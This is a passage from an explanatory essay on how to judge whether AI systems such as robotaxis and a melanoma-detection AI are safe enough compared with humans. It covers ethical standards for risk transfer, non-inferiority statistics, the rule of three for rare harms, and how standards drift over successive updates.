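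| Deaths prevented | Years 1–20 | Years 21–50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early release | 109,000 | 727,000 | 836,000 |
| Late release | 0 | 446,000 | 446,000 |

Early release saves about 390,000 more lives even though the cars learn nothing from it. Most of that difference builds up after year 20, when the cars are equally safe under both policies but early release has put more of them on the road. Learning makes the difference larger, but early release saves more lives without it, provided that the cars are safer than people on the day of release, owners can update them, and drivers switch slowly.

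A public backlash could reverse the result. Kalra herself warned that one crash by a fairly safe car could stop the whole industry. If, in the rough calculation, the government bans the cars in year 5, lifts the ban in year 30, and adoption restarts from nothing, early release prevents about 205,000 deaths, less than half as many as waiting. Early release falls behind only if the ban lasts beyond year 20, when the cars would have gone on sale under the waiting policy. Kalra concluded that the right threshold probably lies "somewhere in between" just better than average and nearly perfect, a more cautious view than her critics usually attribute to her. RAND discloses that her spouse led a robotics company that was developing automated vehicles, and states that he had no influence on the work.

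Events since 2017 have tested parts of this argument. Consumers could not buy such a car in 2020, and companies have introduced robotaxis city by city. By early 2026 Waymo served the public in ten American cities and planned to open in London, while Baidu's Apollo Go ran in Wuhan and other Chinese cities (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). This gradual introduction lets cars learn from real traffic before they are widespread, and a company that owns its whole fleet can update every car. The backlash has also been narrower than Kalra feared. Cruise suspended its robotaxi operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, but Waymo kept expanding.

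The most important input, whether autonomous cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, is still uncertain. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman writes that no company yet has enough data for a credible conclusion about deaths. If the first cars are worse than human drivers, releasing them early causes additional deaths until they improve.

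### Who bears the risk

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) says that perhaps the strongest argument against worrying about the ethics of automated vehicles at all is that delaying them would lead to more deaths. It replies that this argument assumes the right goal is to save the most lives, and that society might reject a lower death toll if more cyclists died.

In an extreme example from Koopman, well-off robotaxi riders face no risk of death, while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. The United States had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, and tripling that gives about 22,600, compared with roughly 40,000 road deaths of all kinds today. Total deaths would fall by more than 17,000, but everyone killed would be outside the cars. Engineers call this a *risk transfer*, because it lowers total risk but raises it for some people. Koopman and Widen also count it as a risk transfer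 when today's road users are exposed to immature cars for the benefit of future road users.

Gains can hide losses inside a single vehicle too. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which a carmaker adds good automatic brakes along with a computer driver that is worse than a person. The car is still safer than the average car on the road, because most cars lack such brakes. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one automated driving feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, even though their cars remained much safer than the national fleet. The brakes made up for the harm the feature did. Such a car will pass an overall standard that compares it only with the average car, but the owner would be safer still with the brakes on and the feature off. Before accepting any trade, a regulator should therefore check whether the carmaker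 could keep the gain without the loss.

Requiring everyone's actual consent would prevent unwanted transfers, but, as the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* explains, it would also give every member of society a veto over any risk to them. A single pedestrian could then block driverless cars, and even buses and ambulances.

Welfare economists faced a similar problem in the 1930s, because almost every policy makes somebody worse off and so fails to be a Pareto improvement. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed weaker tests, which economists now combine under the name Kaldor–Hicks. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do. The change is an actual Pareto improvement only if they do. Otherwise the losers remain worse off, as a pedestrian would if passengers gained at her expense and didn't compensate her.

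An overall standard that converts every harm into money is close to a Kaldor–Hicks test. If the conversion uses what each person would pay to avoid a harm or accept to bear it, the standard also shares that test's bias in favour of the rich. A rich passenger may pay €1,000 to escape a risk that a poor pedestrian, who needs the money more, would bear for €50. Moving the risk from the passenger to the pedestrian would then count as a gain of €950.

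### Accepting a risk in advance

Some philosophers object to adding up gains and losses at all. Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, holds that an action is right only if it can be justified to each person it affects. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A contractualist saves Ann, however many people would get headaches, because no other individual has as much at stake as she does.

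This seems to count against driverless cars. The philosopher Patrick Lin imagines that they halve America's yearly road deaths from 32,000 to 16,000, for example by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 who would otherwise have lived. It is hard to see how anyone could justify the change to those 4,000.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, answer that one should look at each person's risk when the decision is made, before anybody knows who will die. If flying is much safer than sailing, a traveller going from Egypt to South Africa is well advised to fly, even if the plane then crashes. Modern glued-in windscreens occasionally delay a rescue and someone bleeds to death, but they are still in every car user's interest because they lower each user's risk. If driverless cars lower everyone's risk, each of the 4,000 had reason to want them.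 Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin add the condition that the cars must not raise the risk for any group of people, and write that it could be a major ethical problem if they did.

The philosopher Johann Frick has built a general theory on the same idea. Rüger retells Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
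- Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children in full health and fails the other 1,000, and doctors already know which ones.

Rüger scores full health as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0. Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child and Vaccine 1 is worth 8, so anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose Vaccine 2 for her. The same reasoning applies to every child, so Frick chooses Vaccine 2 for all of them, although about 1,000 will die. He would not choose Vaccine 3 over Vaccine 1, because nobody could tell the 1,000 doomed children that it was in their interest. Vaccines 2 and 3 have the same expected results, so an overall standard that counts only those results cannot distinguish them. An every-measure standard that counts deaths and paralysis separately would rule out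 replacing Vaccine 1 with Vaccine 2, because Vaccine 2 causes more deaths.

Rüger thinks Frick's theory goes wrong when information is missing. Suppose the doctors tested the children for the gene that makes Vaccine 3 fail, but lost the records. A thousand children would still die if given the vaccine, but as far as anyone knows, each child's chance of survival is back to 99.9%. Frick must therefore allow the vaccine, though it seems strange that losing the records could make it fair.

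The melanoma AI from the previous section missed fewer cancers overall but more among patients with darker skin. A clinic could deliberately avoid dividing the results by skin tone so that its managers could tell every patient that her expected risk had fallen. Frick's partial answer is that people who decide for others may rely on averages only if finding out more would be unreasonably burdensome. A clinic that has photographs of every patient's skin could easily compare the results by skin tone.

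The rival version of contractualism looks at the outcomes that one can expect, and gives a death full weight even when nobody knows whose it will be. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) shows why many find it too strict. Sooner or later debris from a plane will injure someone on the ground who never flies, and that injury is worse than any one passenger's loss of a flight, so air travel would have to stop. Driverless cars do better than planes under this theory, because people also die if the city keeps human drivers. The strongest complaint on each side is then a death, so the theory gives no way to choose between them without counting how many people die.

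*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for contractualists. They can hardly justify most public policies if they judge by outcomes, but it is unclear how they differ from cost-benefit analysts if they judge by prior risk. The philosopher Suikkanen proposes to count both the harms that occur and the risks that people live under.

Judging by prior risk also fails to explain why we owe people compensation for the harm they actually suffer, as Endörfer argues we do. In his main example, ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of injury from debris. Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses an arm. If fair compensation for an arm is €1 million, a payment that matches prior risk gives everyone €1, including Jeb, for a total of €10 million. Paying €1 million to each of the ten or so people who are injured would cost about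 the same, and Jeb would be fully compensated. A city that lets driverless cars raise anyone's risk should at least guarantee that victims or their families can collect compensation without a long fight over fault.

### One city under several rules

These principles differ in the case of the city from the start of this section, where 800,000 people travel by car and 200,000 only walk.

| | Yearly deaths, human drivers | Yearly deaths, driverless cars | Each person's yearly risk of death |
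|---|---|---|---|
| Car users | 80 | 40 | Falls from 10 to 5 in 100,000 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 25 | Rises from 10 to 12.5 in 100,000 |
| Everyone | 100 | 65 | |

If the city values each prevented death at €3 million, car users gain €120 million, or €150 each, and pedestrians lose €15 million, or €75 each. The car users could pay every pedestrian €75 and keep most of their gain, so the change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test.

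Now suppose a second city has the same number of deaths, but all its million inhabitants walk and ride in the same proportions. Pedestrian deaths still rise from 20 to 25, yet because everyone also rides, each person's total risk falls from 10 to 6.5 in 100,000.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a principle that fits between the two cities. He argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and that this right can be overridden only when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, and all benefit from being allowed to drive. Someone who never rides in a car doesn't share in that exchange, unless she benefits in another way, such as through faster ambulances or cheaper deliveries.

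| Rule | City where pedestrians never ride | City where everyone does both |
|---|---|---|
| Total deaths must fall (overall standard) | Allowed | Allowed |
| No type of road user may lose (every-measure standard) | Refused | Refused |
| Winners could compensate losers (Kaldor–Hicks) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Nobody may end up worse off (actual Pareto improvement) | Allowed only with full compensation | Allowed |
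| Nobody's own risk may rise (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition) | Refused | Allowed |
| The largest single complaint decides (Frick) | Allowed | Allowed |
| The risk must be part of a fair system that benefits each person (Hansson) | Refused unless pedestrians gain in other ways | Allowed |

Frick's theory allows the cars in the first city because a car user has more at stake than a pedestrian. Keeping human drivers exposes each car user to an extra risk of 5 in 100,000, whereas switching exposes each pedestrian to an extra risk of 2.5 in 100,000. But if the same five extra deaths fell on 50,000 pedestrians instead of 200,000, each pedestrian would face an extra risk of 10 in 100,000, and Frick would have to reject the cars. The overall standard would give the same result in both cases, because the total is 65 deaths either way.

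The second city provides the strongest argument against applying the every-measure standard to types of road user. Every inhabitant is safer, yet the cars fail the standard. Real cities fall between the two, since most drivers sometimes walk, but many children, older people and people with little money rarely travel by car. A regulator should find out how much pedestrians and car users overlap before deciding how much weight to give a rise in pedestrian deaths when total deaths fall.

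The German ethics commission of 2017 would apparently let both cities go ahead, because its rule 2 requires only that total harm fall. Koopman and Widen report that rule 3 accepts the risks technology cannot remove once total harm has fallen. Rule 9 is stricter, but it concerns single, unavoidable crashes, where it rejects weighing one life against another. It also protects people who do not benefit from the automation, so a car may not swerve into a bystander to save its passengers. The commission allowed that reducing the number of innocent victims might sometimes be justified.

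Single crashes and statistics are hard to keep apart in software. An engineer might set the car to brake a little later for pedestrians because hard braking causes rear-end crashes that injure passengers. That moves risk from passengers to pedestrians much as the swerve does, except that nobody knows in advance which pedestrian will be hit.

### Limits that no saving can buy off

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, treat a lower total as just one requirement among several. In their view an acceptable automated vehicle must meet all of these:

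- total harm no higher than with human drivers in comparable vehicles and conditions;
- no net transfer of risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups;
- almost no driving that would count as negligent in a person, and competent defensive driving;
- conformity with the industry's own safety standards;
- no unreasonable risk from any particular behaviour, however good the overall record;
- proper treatment of ethical concerns, including openness, accountability, and not using test drivers to absorb the blame for immature technology.

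The negligence requirement is based on how the law treats people. A surgeon who carelessly runs over a pedestrian cannot excuse it by pointing to the thousand patients she has saved. Koopman and Widen see no reason why a fleet's good record should excuse a computer driver's negligence.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) proposes that engineers define a safe system as one that satisfies a set of constraints, rather than one that minimises risk. Its examples include harms that a crash count leaves out. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, often by stopping in the way, and nobody could definitively show that any of these incidents had hurt a person.

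Koopman's more recent list adds the safety of the whole transport system. He wants regulators to count deaths per inhabitant as well as per mile, since cheap robotaxis might draw people out of safer trains and buses. He also rejects weighting the different harms, because any set of weights lets safety gains for one group outweigh losses for another. He borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", which means setting a good-enough level for each requirement and accepting any option that meets them all.

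Koopman's requirements are close to the every-measure standard but differ from it in two ways. He forbids a "substantive" increase in risk to any group, so he would tolerate a small one. Some of his requirements also have nothing to do with how well people drive, so a car could beat human drivers on every measure and still fail because its maker ignored an industry standard.

To show that a lower total is not enough, Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but that every victim is a child on a school-zone crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Hardly anyone would call this a success. But the example combines an increase in child deaths with lawbreaking and an obvious defect, so it is unclear which of these people object to. The company could also keep its cars out of school zones, which would save the children as well as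 the 30,000 people already spared each year. The outcome is intolerable largely because it is easy to avoid. When nobody knows how to remove such a pattern without losing the benefit, the argument for refusing the technology is much weaker.

Koopman accepts that his approach may save somewhat fewer lives at first. He argues that it will win public acceptance and that safety can then improve. That may be right, but each added requirement can delay release, and he does not estimate how many people would die during that delay.

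### Judging each crash on its own

Koopman expects the public to be stricter than any regulator. People give a robotaxi company no credit for crashes that did not happen, and Koopman's *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* predicts that after every dramatic crash they will ask whether a human driver, usually meaning themselves, would have avoided it.

Koopman uses the Cruise crash as an example. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi struck the pedestrian and stopped, then lost track of the person underneath it and pulled over, dragging the victim along the street. Koopman finds five failings. Human drivers make some of the same mistakes, such as not slowing down for someone on a crossing, and even an alert driver could not have reacted fast enough to stop before the impact.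 But no reasonable driver would forget within seconds that a person was under the car, and Koopman expects people to find that failing the hardest to forgive.

Koopman's test is a third standard, and it is stricter than the other two. It goes case by case, requiring that the AI crash only in situations where a human driver would also crash. The other two standards only compare numbers of crashes, in total or by category. If all crashes are equally bad, an AI that passes Koopman's test and avoids at least one human crash also passes the other two, but an AI that passes those two can still fail Koopman's. Suppose that human drivers would crash in 10 of 1,000 dangerous situations and the AI in only one. If the two fail independently, the AI has a 99% chance of failing Koopman's test despite being ten times as safe, because its one crash will probably be in a situation that human drivers would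 have handled without crashing.

But people also fail where machines would not. RAND attributes more than 90% of crashes to human error, and Groves mentions the common argument that automated cars are never drunk, distracted or tired. In the example, human drivers have at least nine crashes that the AI would have avoided, so they do far worse on the same test. Koopman and Widen concede that people make every type of mistake in their catalogue of robotaxi incidents. A regulator who applied the case-by-case standard only to the AI would keep human drivers, who are more dangerous, on the road indefinitely.

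Koopman is mainly predicting how people will react, and he considers the test unfair in some ways because hindsight makes almost any crash look avoidable. His prediction is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Cruise was also accused of hiding the dragging from officials, so its troubles do not show what the crash alone would have caused.

Asking whether a competent driver would have avoided a crash is still useful. If the answer is yes, engineers have probably found something to fix, and a court may find negligence. A government can license a fleet because of its overall record and still hold the company liable for each careless crash.

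### Groups, errors and explanations

How much the choice of standard matters depends on what gets worse.

The standards differ most when the loss falls on a *group*. The improved melanoma AI passes the overall standard but fails the every-measure standard if skin tone is one of the measures. It also fails Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition, because patients with darker skin can see in advance that their risk rises. The clinic could do better by having the AI examine patients with lighter skin and dermatologists examine the rest. The AI would then miss six cancers and the dermatologists two, for a total of eight, compared with nine if the AI examined everyone and ten if the dermatologists did. The clinic would have to make sure that patients with darker skin did not wait longer as a result.

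A loss on one *type of error* is easier to justify, because the people who bear it usually get the gain too. With the clinic's original AI, if all patients face the same odds, each takes on an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of a missed melanoma and avoids a 9-in-100 chance of a needless operation. The AI still fails the every-measure standard, but a contractualist can apply the overall standard to each patient and ask whether the exchange is good for her. Patients will disagree. On these two errors alone, anyone who considers a missed melanoma more than 900 times as bad as a needless operation should prefer the dermatologist, and the clinic could let her choose one. The AI fails the case-by-case standard if it misses even one cancer that a dermatologist would have caught.

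Losing a *quality* such as an explanation or a right of appeal is harder to put into numbers, though part of it can be counted. Suppose that officials who decide 1,000 benefit claims get 100 wrong, and that appeals correct 60 of those. An AI gets only 50 wrong but allows no appeal. A manager who applies the overall standard but compares only first decisions will wrongly choose the AI, which leaves 50 people with the wrong result when the officials would leave 40.

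Even if the AI made just 30 errors, claimants might have nobody who had to give them a reason or hear their answer. Endörfer describes a contractualist distinction between objecting to a practice because of the burden it places on you and objecting to the kind of conduct it permits. A claimant can reasonably make the second kind of objection to such a system, whatever its error rate. Someone who applies the overall standard has to decide how much that objection counts, whereas under the every-measure standard it is enough to block the AI. The case-by-case standard requires some form of review, because somebody has to look at the claim again to know whether a person would have decided it differently. Often the office can have both the AI and a hearing, by letting the AI make the first decision and keeping officials to explain it and hear appeals. If they still corrected 60% of the errors,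 only 12 of the AI's 30 would remain.

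## Testing whether an AI is no worse on any measure

So far the clinic's managers have known the true long-run rates. In practice they would have to infer from a limited number of patients' results whether the AI is no worse than the dermatologists on each measure.

Suppose the dermatologists examine 100 people who have melanoma, the AI examines another 100, and each misses 20. Luck affects both results. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in miss rates, a range calculated so that it contains the true difference in 95% of such studies, runs from 11 percentage points in the AI's favour to 11 points against it. An AI that truly misses 25 melanomas in every 100, where dermatologists miss 20, would do at least as well as them in about one in five studies of this size. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the American drug regulator,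 includes the same kind of case, in which two drugs do equally well in a trial but the interval is too wide to show that the new one is no worse.

Researchers often report "no significant difference" between an AI and human workers, which readers mistake for evidence that the two are equal. The smaller the study, the more likely it is to find no significant difference, even when the AI is worse. If each group had only ten patients, and dermatologists missed two melanomas while the AI missed five, the difference would still not be significant. A developer could therefore get this result by testing very few patients.

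More patients make the interval narrower, but it always has some width. If the AI is exactly as good as the dermatologists, the upper end of the interval will be above zero in about 97.5% of studies, however large they are. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to these tests, explains that only an infinite sample could show exact equality. Without a margin, an AI can pass only if the study shows that it is better than the dermatologists. To show that it is merely no worse, the clinic has to decide how much worse the AI can be and still pass.

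### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers call a test with such a margin a *non-inferiority test*. It starts from the assumption that the AI is unacceptably worse and asks whether the data rule that out. If a is the AI's true rate of some harm, h is the human rate and M is the margin, the two hypotheses are:

H₀: a − h ≥ M (the AI is worse by the margin or more)

H₁: a − h < M (the AI is better, equal, or worse by less than the margin)

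The AI passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for a − h lies below M. An AI that is worse by exactly M has a 2.5% chance of passing, and an even worse AI has a smaller chance.

Small margins require large samples. The table shows how many melanomas each group must contain for an AI to have an 80% chance of passing if it and the dermatologists both miss 20% of melanomas.

| Margin (extra melanomas missed per 100) | Melanomas needed in each group |
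|---|---|
| 10 | 250 |
| 5 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 1 | 25,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed for the test. The clinic's first margin allowed one extra miss per 10,000 people checked. Fifty of those people have melanoma, so the margin is 2 extra misses per 100 melanomas, and the clinic would have to check about 1.3 million people in each group to find enough cases. It could avoid most of that work by giving the AI and the dermatologists the same stored photographs of confirmed melanomas. But the clinic's original AI, whose true rate is 11 missed melanomas per 10,000 people checked, compared with 10 for dermatologists, would still fail the test 97.5% of the time because its shortfall is as large as the margin.

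Drug regulators base margins on the benefit of the existing treatment. The FDA gives the example of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials showed that the standard drug, streptokinase, cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and by at least 2.1 after allowing for chance. Doctors decided that a new drug must keep at least half of that benefit, so the trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than streptokinase's. The trial did so, and the FDA approved reteplase.

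This method would be far too lenient for an AI that is supposed to be no worse than people. If dermatologists find 80% of melanomas and nobody would find any without them, an AI could keep half the benefit by finding 40%. When giving patients a placebo would be unethical, the FDA's test is mainly meant to show that a new drug works, and the guidance warns that "non-inferior" does not mean as effective. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft whose consultation closed in May 2026, adds that a large benefit from the old treatment does not make a large loss of that benefit acceptable.

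An AI can pass the test even in a study that shows it is worse. If the margin is 5 points and the interval for the AI's shortfall runs from 1 to 4 points, the AI is almost certainly worse than the dermatologists, but by less than the margin. A clinic should therefore publish the interval as well as whether the AI passed.

Careless research also makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass, because mistakes usually blur the difference between the treatments. In a trial meant to show that a treatment is better, the same blurring makes failure more likely. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. In the clinic, this could happen if dermatologists quietly rechecked some of the AI's patients.

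### Passing on every measure at once

To apply the every-measure standard, the clinic runs a non-inferiority test on each measure, with its own margin Mᵢ, and accepts the AI only if it passes them all. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*:

H₀: aᵢ − hᵢ ≥ Mᵢ for at least one i

H₁: aᵢ − hᵢ < Mᵢ for every i

Researchers who run many tests normally have to make each one stricter, because every extra test adds another chance of passing by luck. If an AI needed to pass only one of ten independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing it, a system that was unacceptable on all ten would have a 22% chance of passing overall. The intersection-union test needs no such correction, because the AI must pass every test. If the AI is unacceptably worse at finding melanomas, it can pass overall only by wrongly passing the melanoma test, and the chance of that is at most 2.5%,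 however many other tests there are.

A good system will often fail if it must pass a separate test on every measure. Suppose an AI is good enough on every measure, and each test is large enough to give it an 80% chance of passing. If the results are independent, its chance of passing five tests is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and its chance of passing ten is about 11%. To have an 80% chance of passing all ten, it needs about a 98% chance of passing each one (the tenth root of 0.8).

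| Number of measures | Chance of passing all, at 80% each | Chance needed on each to pass all with 80% | Data needed per measure, compared with a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 2 | 64% | 89% | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 33% | 96% | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 11% | 98% | 2 times |
| 96 | Almost zero | 99.8% | 2.9 times |

The last column is less discouraging than the others, because a clinic that doubles its data can test ten measures as reliably as it tested one. The 96 patient-group comparisons discussed earlier would each need less than three times as much data, but the data for each would have to come from one small group of patients, such as older women with dark skin photographed on one type of camera.

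*Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints* explains that the chance of passing every test depends on how the results are correlated. If ten results always rose and fell together, the chance of passing all ten would be 80%, rather than the 11% for independent results. Real measures are usually partly correlated, so a clinic that assumes independence will tend to collect more data than it needs.

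A clinic might skip margins and intervals and just check that the AI's observed figure is no worse than the dermatologists' on each measure. An AI exactly as good as the dermatologists has about a one-in-two chance of looking worse on any given measure, so its chance of looking no worse on all ten is (½)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Anyone who applied the every-measure standard to raw results would therefore reject almost every AI that is as good as people.

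### No worse on all, better on at least one

The every-measure standard also requires the AI to be better at something. Biostatisticians have a matching trial design, which Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, apply to updates of medical AI. They take it from work by Bloch and colleagues. An update is acceptable if it is non-inferior on all measures and superior on at least one:

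aᵢ − hᵢ < Mᵢ for every i, and aᵢ < hᵢ for at least one i.

Here h stands for the version already in use, but it could equally stand for the dermatologists. The margins make this looser than true dominance.

The second half does need a correction if improvement on any measure will do. An AI that equals the dermatologists on four independent measures has almost a 10% chance of appearing significantly better on at least one. The clinic can divide the permitted error among the four, using 0.625% for each instead of 2.5%, or name in advance the measure that must improve. *Biomarker-guided duration of antibiotic treatment in children* specified in advance that its method for deciding when to stop antibiotics would count as a success only if it was no less safe and also shortened intravenous treatment.

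Drug regulators accept designs of this kind only if the existing treatment has a well-established effect and researchers fix the measures, margins and order of tests before they see the results. The FDA warns against using ordinary 95% confidence intervals when a trial tests both non-inferiority and superiority on several measures. If a trial fails to show that a drug is better, neither regulator normally lets the company switch afterwards to claiming that it is no worse.

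The FDA and the European Medicines Agency differ on whether a gain elsewhere can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows one for a drug with fewer serious side effects or another important advantage. The European agency would accept a modest loss in effectiveness in return for an advantage demonstrated in the trial, but it would not let a company widen the margin on the basis of an expected advantage. The European rule is the better model for AI, since developers can easily promise savings or convenience that never arrive. Both regulators still decide on the overall balance of benefit and risk, so a "no worse on all" test informs an overall judgement but does not replace it.

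### Harms too rare to count

While a clinic can collect more photographs to test an AI, a car company cannot ethically cause more deaths to get more data. The best possible test result for a very rare harm is that it never happens, but even this proves little until the test has run for a long time.

Suppose that the chance of a death on any mile is p. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than p, a company must drive so far that a fleet with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of avoiding a death:

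(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

Under the *rule of three*, if n trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. An AI that finds all 100 melanomas in a test could still have a true miss rate of 3%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016), another RAND report, applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 2.996, the value rounded to "three", by 0.0000000109 gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years. Fleets have grown since 2016, and 3,000 cars driving at the same rate would need only about five months. But a company that changes its software during that time has to argue that the earlier miles still count.

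The figure is slightly too low. In 2016, the website Driverless Future objected that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people, so the deaths are not independent. Counting crashes raises the requirement by 9%, to about 300 million miles, based on the site's figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes.

The larger problem is that a safe fleet may well fail the test. Over 275 million miles, a fleet with the human death rate would have three deaths on average and a 5% chance of none. The chance of none would be 22% for a fleet twice as safe and 74% for a fleet ten times as safe. After one death, the company would need 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

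Showing an improvement takes even more driving. If the cars are truly 20% safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate that 5 billion miles give an even chance of proving at 95% confidence that they are safer than people, and 11 billion miles give an 80% chance. For a 5% improvement, an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such calculations because they use a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommend the bell curve only above 30 events, so the objection matters little for a 20% improvement, where 5 billion miles would already involve about 43 deaths. But for cars that are 90% safer, the formula gives 70 million miles, which cannot be right, since even a perfect record needs 275 million.

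The every-measure standard is much harder to test because it splits rare events into even rarer categories. About a fifth of Americans killed on the roads are pedestrians, so showing that a fleet kills no more pedestrians than human drivers do would take about 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death. But a city might have enough data to compare minor crashes within weeks.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot prove self-driving cars safe before release through test driving alone, and recommended other kinds of testing, limited pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence arrives. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that their calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. It proposes estimating how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already have from design and testing. This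 approach is more realistic and could require fewer miles, but the result depends partly on how much initial confidence was justified.

### What the remedies cost

*Fixing the measures and sample sizes in advance* prevents evaluators from searching for measures that favor the AI or finding "no difference" because a study was tiny. The clinic could require at least 1,000 melanomas in each skin-tone group before drawing a conclusion. If melanoma is rare in one group, collecting that many cases may take years or require many hospitals to cooperate. In the meantime, the dermatologists keep the work even if the AI is better.

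*Wider margins* reduce the amount of data needed. If the cars are truly 20% safer and the city accepts anything less than 10% worse than human drivers, the required distance falls from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test as an option for this case, where people expect the cars to be better but would tolerate a small shortfall. But wider margins also let more bad systems through. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, simulated 174 medical trials with the margins that the researchers had used. They assumed that 69% of the new treatments were truly worse than the old ones. In the median trial, a treatment that passed still had a 56% chance of being worse. The result depends heavily on that assumption, but it shows that a pass is weak evidence of equality when the margin is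 wide and developers submit many inferior systems. The European Medicines Agency also says that researchers should not choose an "arbitrary achievable margin" when the proper one would need too large a trial, and should instead admit that they cannot show what they wanted to show.

*Counting more frequent events* can make an otherwise impossible test practical. By the rule of three, a fleet needs 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers, but only 3.9 million without a reported injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash. Injuries and crashes are useful proxies for deaths only if the machine's crashes are as likely to kill as people's. A car that avoids scrapes in car parks but sometimes fails to brake on fast roads would do well on crashes but badly on deaths. The human figures are also too low, because people do not report every crash. Kalra and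 Paddock cite an estimate that raises the injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles, so a company that reports every injury could wrongly appear worse than human drivers.

*Pooling* uses results from all groups to improve the estimate for each one. Suppose that across all patients the AI misses 2 fewer melanomas per 100 than the dermatologists. Among patients with darker skin it misses 10 more per 100, but each side examined only 50 melanomas in that group, so the interval runs from 6 fewer to 26 more. If an analyst assumes that the true difference in a group is typically within about 4 points of the overall average, the estimate for darker skin shrinks from 10 more to 0.4 more, and the interval narrows to between 7 fewer and 7 more. If the analyst assumes a typical spread of 16 points instead, the estimate is 7.6 more. Pooling stops the clinic from rejecting an AI because of a few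 unlucky cases. But it assumes that the groups are alike, which the test was meant to check, so it is least suitable when there is a known reason for the AI to fail in one group.

### How standards drift down

A margin that is harmless once can do damage if developers use it repeatedly. Suppose the dermatologists find 80% of melanomas and the margin is 5 points. The first AI finds 77% and replaces them. The second is compared with the first and finds 74%, and the third is compared with the second and finds 71%. Each is within the margin of the one before, but the third finds 9 fewer melanomas in every 100 than the dermatologists did. Drug researchers call this *biocreep*.

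An AI can get worse on every measure over a series of updates even if each update must be better at something. Feng and colleagues simulated a developer whose updates alternate between two measures, the share of sick patients an AI detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. Each update loses half the allowed margin on one measure and gains a quarter of it on the other. With a margin of 5 points, each pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points, and ten updates lower them by 6.25 points, although every update was "no worse on all, better on one" compared with the version before it. When the simulated regulator compared each version only with its predecessor, the final version was clearly worse than the first on both measures. Requiring each version to pass against every previously approved version kept this decline under control.

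That protection can slow down improvements. In another simulation, where updates went through long periods of getting better and worse, the regulator that compared each update only with the latest version had the best average performance, because its tests were less demanding. Comparing every update only with the original version did worst. It stopped performance from falling far below the starting point, but allowed the developer to lose all later gains.

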